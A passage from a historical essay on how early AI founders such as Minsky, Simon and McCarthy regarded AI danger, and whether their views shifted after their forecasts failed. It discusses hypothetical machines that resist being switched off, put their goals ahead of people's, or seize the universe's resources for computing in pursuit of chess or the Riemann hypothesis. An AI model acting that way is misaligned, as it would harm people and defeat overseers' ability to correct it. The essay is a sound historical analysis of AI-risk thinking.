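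A few people came close to this idea much earlier. McCarthy saw in 1972 that a machine might find it easier to control its designer than to please him. Good's selfish machine, which would rather grow than be replaced, has a kind of instinct for self-preservation. But Good assumed the selfishness and did not argue that an unselfish goal could have the same effect.

The missing idea partly excuses the founders. If a machine has no reason to resist, its makers can correct a wrong goal by switching the machine off and trying again, as Samuel did with his checkers program. On that view, it was reasonable to build first and fix problems as they appeared. Nobody in the 1960s had clearly explained why this might stop working once machines became capable enough.

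But the founders had less of an excuse than this suggests. In Wiener's examples, a bottle factory and a war machine did harm without resisting anybody, and a nuclear war would leave no chance to try again. Good's warning about extermination had been in print since 1959. The founders did not need a complete theory of how machines might fail before considering the consequences, just as engineers do not need one for a dam before considering the town below it. Minsky had already asked in public whether people could keep control.

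## Did their views change after the forecasts failed?

Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion passed in 1967, and his deadline for machines that could do any work a man can do passed in 1980. The founders' statements about danger after the forecasts failed may help explain why they had been calm earlier.

A founder who was calm because he trusted machines to pursue only the goals people programmed into them should have stayed calm after the forecasts failed, since that argument doesn't depend on when the machines arrive. One who was calm because he was excited or wanted funding might have voiced his worries once the excitement had faded. Samuel was still defending his argument in 1981, which fits the first explanation.

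This is a fairly weak test, because a founder who stayed calm after the forecasts failed may just have thought there was now plenty of time. A founder who grew more worried as the machines seemed further away would be more informative, though he might have had other reasons, such as something he had read. People also misremember what they used to think, as Minsky may have done when he said in the 1990s that he had believed in "realism" in 1970. The founders' later writings are therefore good evidence of their later views but weaker evidence of what they thought in the 1960s.

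### Minsky and the genie

Of all the founders, Minsky (1984) described the danger most fully, in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*. Vinge's characters plug themselves into a computer network and control its programs by something like sorcery. Minsky thought real programming would come to work in a similar way. People would show a computer what they wanted through gestures and examples, and an intelligent program would write the detailed instructions, which nobody would need to understand. He looked forward to this, but he described three "serious risks" it brought.

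One was that people would leave the choice of method to the machine. The more methods a servant can choose from, he argued, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and we may not find out that it misunderstood us until it is too late. If one in every hundred ways of cutting a factory's heating bill were disastrous, such as letting the pipes freeze, a program that considered three methods would have about a 3 per cent chance of having a disastrous one among them. With 300 methods, the chance would be about 95 per cent, and the disastrous method may well be the cheapest.

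Another risk was that people deceive themselves into thinking they know what they want and merely can't express it clearly. Minsky thought this was wrong because a mind has no single, simple self with well-defined wishes: "we simply aren't made that way". His revised web version of the epilogue adds a sentence, missing from the "Society of Mind" version, saying that our goals are themselves ambiguous. This goes further than Wiener, who told people to make sure that a machine's goal was the one they really desired. If Minsky was right, there may be no such goal to find. His view also undermines Samuel's argument, because knowing that a machine's intentions come from its programmer is little comfort if the programmer's own intentions are confused.

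Minsky's "ultimate risk" was that people would build goal-seeking programs that made themselves more and more powerful. He expected people to be tempted both by the power and by the chance to avoid working out what they wanted. He suggested that anyone offered three wishes by a genie would first ask to be told what to wish for. But it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. Even machines built to help people might do this, like the robots in a Jack Williamson story that set out to protect people from themselves.

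The afterword's date is slightly uncertain. The web version is dated October 1984, but Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes what it says is the original text and dates it to 1983. Both versions include the warning about careless design.

This is nearly an alarm, since Minsky said in public that machines might act against us, and blaming careless design implies that designers ought to be careful. But he didn't say what they should do or when they should start, and most of the essay is about how little people know of their own minds. He also published it at the back of a science fiction book. The blogger ^z (2024) reports in *MarvinMinskySpeaks* that Minsky used much of the same material in an after-dinner speech to a personal-computer conference in 1985, though he may not have mentioned the risks there.

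By then he had also stopped giving dates. He thought hardware was no longer much of an obstacle, since memory that had cost a million dollars in the 1960s now cost a hundred. Researchers lacked most of the knowledge they needed to make machines intelligent, and he would say only "Never say 'Never'" about when, if ever, they would have it. In 1967 he had expected the problem to be substantially solved within a generation, so he described the danger in more detail after he had become less sure when it would arrive.

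### The machine that wanted more computers

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI credits Minsky with a more specific example. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, a machine designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers to help it. The goal sounds harmless, since the hypothesis is a mathematical conjecture, unproven since 1859, that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

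It is unclear when or where Minsky said this. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* entry says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him, in slightly different words. A better-documented version involves chess. Muehlhauser quotes Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, on a conversation with Minsky in about 1990. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. Similarly, he said, a machine trying to play perfect chess might make it a subgoal to convert the resources of the universe into computers.

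The number of possible chess games shows why the machine could use so many computers. Simon put it at about 10¹²⁰ in a mid-1980s talk, *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*. The strongest programs of the time examined a million branches, or several million, before each move. A machine a billion times as powerful could examine about 10¹⁵, which is still a negligible fraction of the total. Unlike an infant, which can stop once it has had its drink, a machine searching for perfect chess could always use another computer.

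In the afterword, Minsky had blamed careless design for machines that put their goals first. The chess machine harms people even when it does exactly what its designer asked, because they are using resources it could turn into computers. This is a large part of the argument that Omohundro published in 2008. If Drexler remembered correctly, Minsky had it about 18 years earlier, but he mentioned it to a student, which warned hardly anyone. Drexler was writing in 2015, when the idea was well known, and that may have sharpened his memory of the conversation.

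Minsky may have expected people to catch such mistakes early. In *The Turing Option*, a novel he wrote with Harry Harrison, a programmer forbids a robot to do the same thing twice, then sends it across the room for some paper. Since every step has to differ from the last, the robot twists itself into ever stranger positions while a visitor laughs. The programmer tells it to stop, it stops, and he decides to add a supervising program that allows repetition when it leads to progress. A comic scene in a novel is weak evidence of what Minsky believed, but it illustrates how a misspecified goal can do no harm because the robot is slow, its mistake is obvious, and it obeys.

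### Would it matter if they replaced us?

In October 1994 *Scientific American* published another article by Minsky, the cheerful *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). He expected people to replace worn-out body parts, then improve their brains, and eventually replace their brains entirely using nanotechnology. They could then decide how long to live, and could choose immortality. He also discussed "mind children" that would think a million times faster than we do. The answer to the title's question in the magazine's summary was "Yes", and the hosts of a podcast about the article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (2024), gave Minsky's answer as "Yes, but they will be our children."

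The article is evidence that Minsky was serious in 1966 when he hinted that we might not want to control such machines. Someone who thinks of intelligent machines as his descendants may not mind if they take over, just as most parents don't mind if their children outlive them.

The afterword also shows signs of this attitude. Minsky argued there that we are already processes running inside machines, our brains, so a simulated life could be very much like a real one. In the same essay, he described machines that might put their goals ahead of ours and suggested that people could become machines without losing much.

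These views are compatible, but accepting that machines will replace us doesn't address the danger in Minsky's own examples. The chess machine would leave a universe of computers working on chess, with nobody in it who had inherited anything from us. People who hope machines will be our "mind children" have as much reason to fear that result as people who want to stay human. If the slightest carelessness can make a powerful machine's goals go wrong, we would have to design worthy successors very carefully, but Minsky doesn't seem to have drawn that conclusion.

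I think he was probably calm in part because he accepted that machines would replace us. That would have removed the fear of being superseded, which Turing had thought could be reasonable, and left only the fear of a mistake. It might also have put him off some precautions, because a rule that kept machines permanently below us would prevent the future he hoped for. But the clear evidence dates from 1984 and later, and the only evidence from the 1960s is half a sentence.

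### The dangers Simon named

Simon also continued to write about what computers would do to society. His article "What Computers Mean for Man and Society" came out in *Science* in 1977, and Pylyshyn and Bannon later reprinted it in *Perspectives on the Computer Revolution*. The title of his 1981 article, "Prometheus or Pandora", allowed for the possibility that computers would do harm. According to its summary, computers may challenge one of man's "most cherished illusions", that he alone can think, but can also show him how to live in harmony with nature. The threat here is to human pride, and by calling this belief an illusion, Simon implied that people would be better off without it.

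He had not become more modest about what computers could do. In an interview in *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983), he said there were "no discernible limits" to what people could program them to do. In the mid-1980s talk, to a military audience, he predicted that AI would in time cover all of human thinking. But he no longer said when, and he expected the change to come "gradually, not suddenly", because it would take enormous investment. He still thought physical work on rough ground would be among the last to be automated. In 1960 he had expected people to keep operating earth-moving equipment, and now he told the officers that professors and naval planners were easier to automate than bulldozer drivers.

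The talk ends with the dangers he thought important. He said that change causes hardship for many people, and that society should do more to help them through it without stopping progress. He then listed overpopulation, the bomb, damage to the environment and scarce resources. He saw these as fundamentally "the problems of ourselves", and thought AI could help by teaching people to think, plan and cooperate better. The list is much the same as the one in his 1966 letter about automation, and does not include loss of control over machines.

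Simon did come close to the subject. He called it "perfectly true" that a computer can do only what it is programmed to do, but added that it doesn't always do what its programmer thought it would. Wiener had made the same point in answer to Samuel. Simon had also told the same audience that the military had been automating its early warning systems for thirty years. Someone who believed both might be expected to ask what happens when a warning system surprises its programmers. Simon used the first point only to show that computers can be creative, and went on to describe his program BACON, which had rediscovered one of Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

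This makes it unlikely that Simon was calm because he trusted programmed goals as Samuel did. It seems more likely that he never connected the surprises he enjoyed in the laboratory with any danger outside it. A wish to promote AI doesn't explain this talk very well either. AI was fashionable again, his audience had money, and he complained that scepticism had made research harder to fund, yet he promised only steady progress in robotics and no "sudden miracles". Although he had become more careful about his promises, he was no more worried about AI than before.

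### McCarthy's advice to Minsky

By 1977 McCarthy was saying that human-level machines might take "five to 500 years", so his forecast could no longer fail within a generation. His opinion of the threat appears in his comments on a draft paper that Minsky had sent him. McCarthy (1976) told Minsky that he had promised to discuss the problems and promises of AI but had only recounted the opinions of science fiction writers, which "seems inadequate". McCarthy suggested that he either say more or change the introduction. Eight years later Minsky did say more, but he still took his examples from science fiction.

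McCarthy thought Minsky underestimated how far the need for a plot had distorted those writers' ideas. A story needs roughly equal opponents and a hero whose efforts make the difference. It also needs an idea that nobody has until the climax, although in real life most people would have had it years earlier. This is a fair criticism of the stories, but a conflict with a superhuman machine wouldn't be any safer just because it was too unequal to make a good plot.

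Minsky's draft had evidently brought up HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001* that turns on its crew. McCarthy replied that people should not give "operational powers" to a program they don't understand well where its actions could lead to disaster. Even when a program only gives advice, he wrote, using that advice to get ideas is different from following it trustingly. This advice was more careful than his 1972 suggestion that people could ask the machine itself how best to use it.

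As in his review that same year of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy wanted machines to show their users the full consequences of each plan, and he considered it "attainable" to make them obey as well. He claimed that the dangers would differ from the ones in fiction, not that there would be none. In *Social Consequences of Computer Technology* (1980), McCarthy wrote that the computer revolution, announced continuously since the 1950s, "hasn't happened yet" but was getting started. He had in mind home computers and new ways of living, comparable to those that came with the car and the telephone. He was writing about computers in general, so his leaving out machines that might threaten people is little evidence of whether he feared them.

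### Who moved, and which way?

Minsky's views changed the most, and he became more worried. In 1966 he had asked whether we could keep control, and by about 1990 he could explain how a machine might harm us while pursuing a goal as innocent as chess. This partly supports the idea that excitement had held him back, since he explained the danger most clearly after his forecasts had become vague. But he had raised the question of control at the height of the excitement, and his afterword to a novel about sorcery was a natural place to write about wishes that go wrong. The afterword also shows that he did not trust programmed goals, so such trust cannot be why he still called for no precautions.

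Simon abandoned the dates he had forecast but kept his opinions, as we would expect if he had always assumed that machines would work for people and that the real dangers came from people. McCarthy was confident in 1972 that careful designers could make machines safe, and he still was in 1976, though he had added some conditions. His confidence, like Samuel's, depended on what programmers could do rather than on when human-level machines would arrive.
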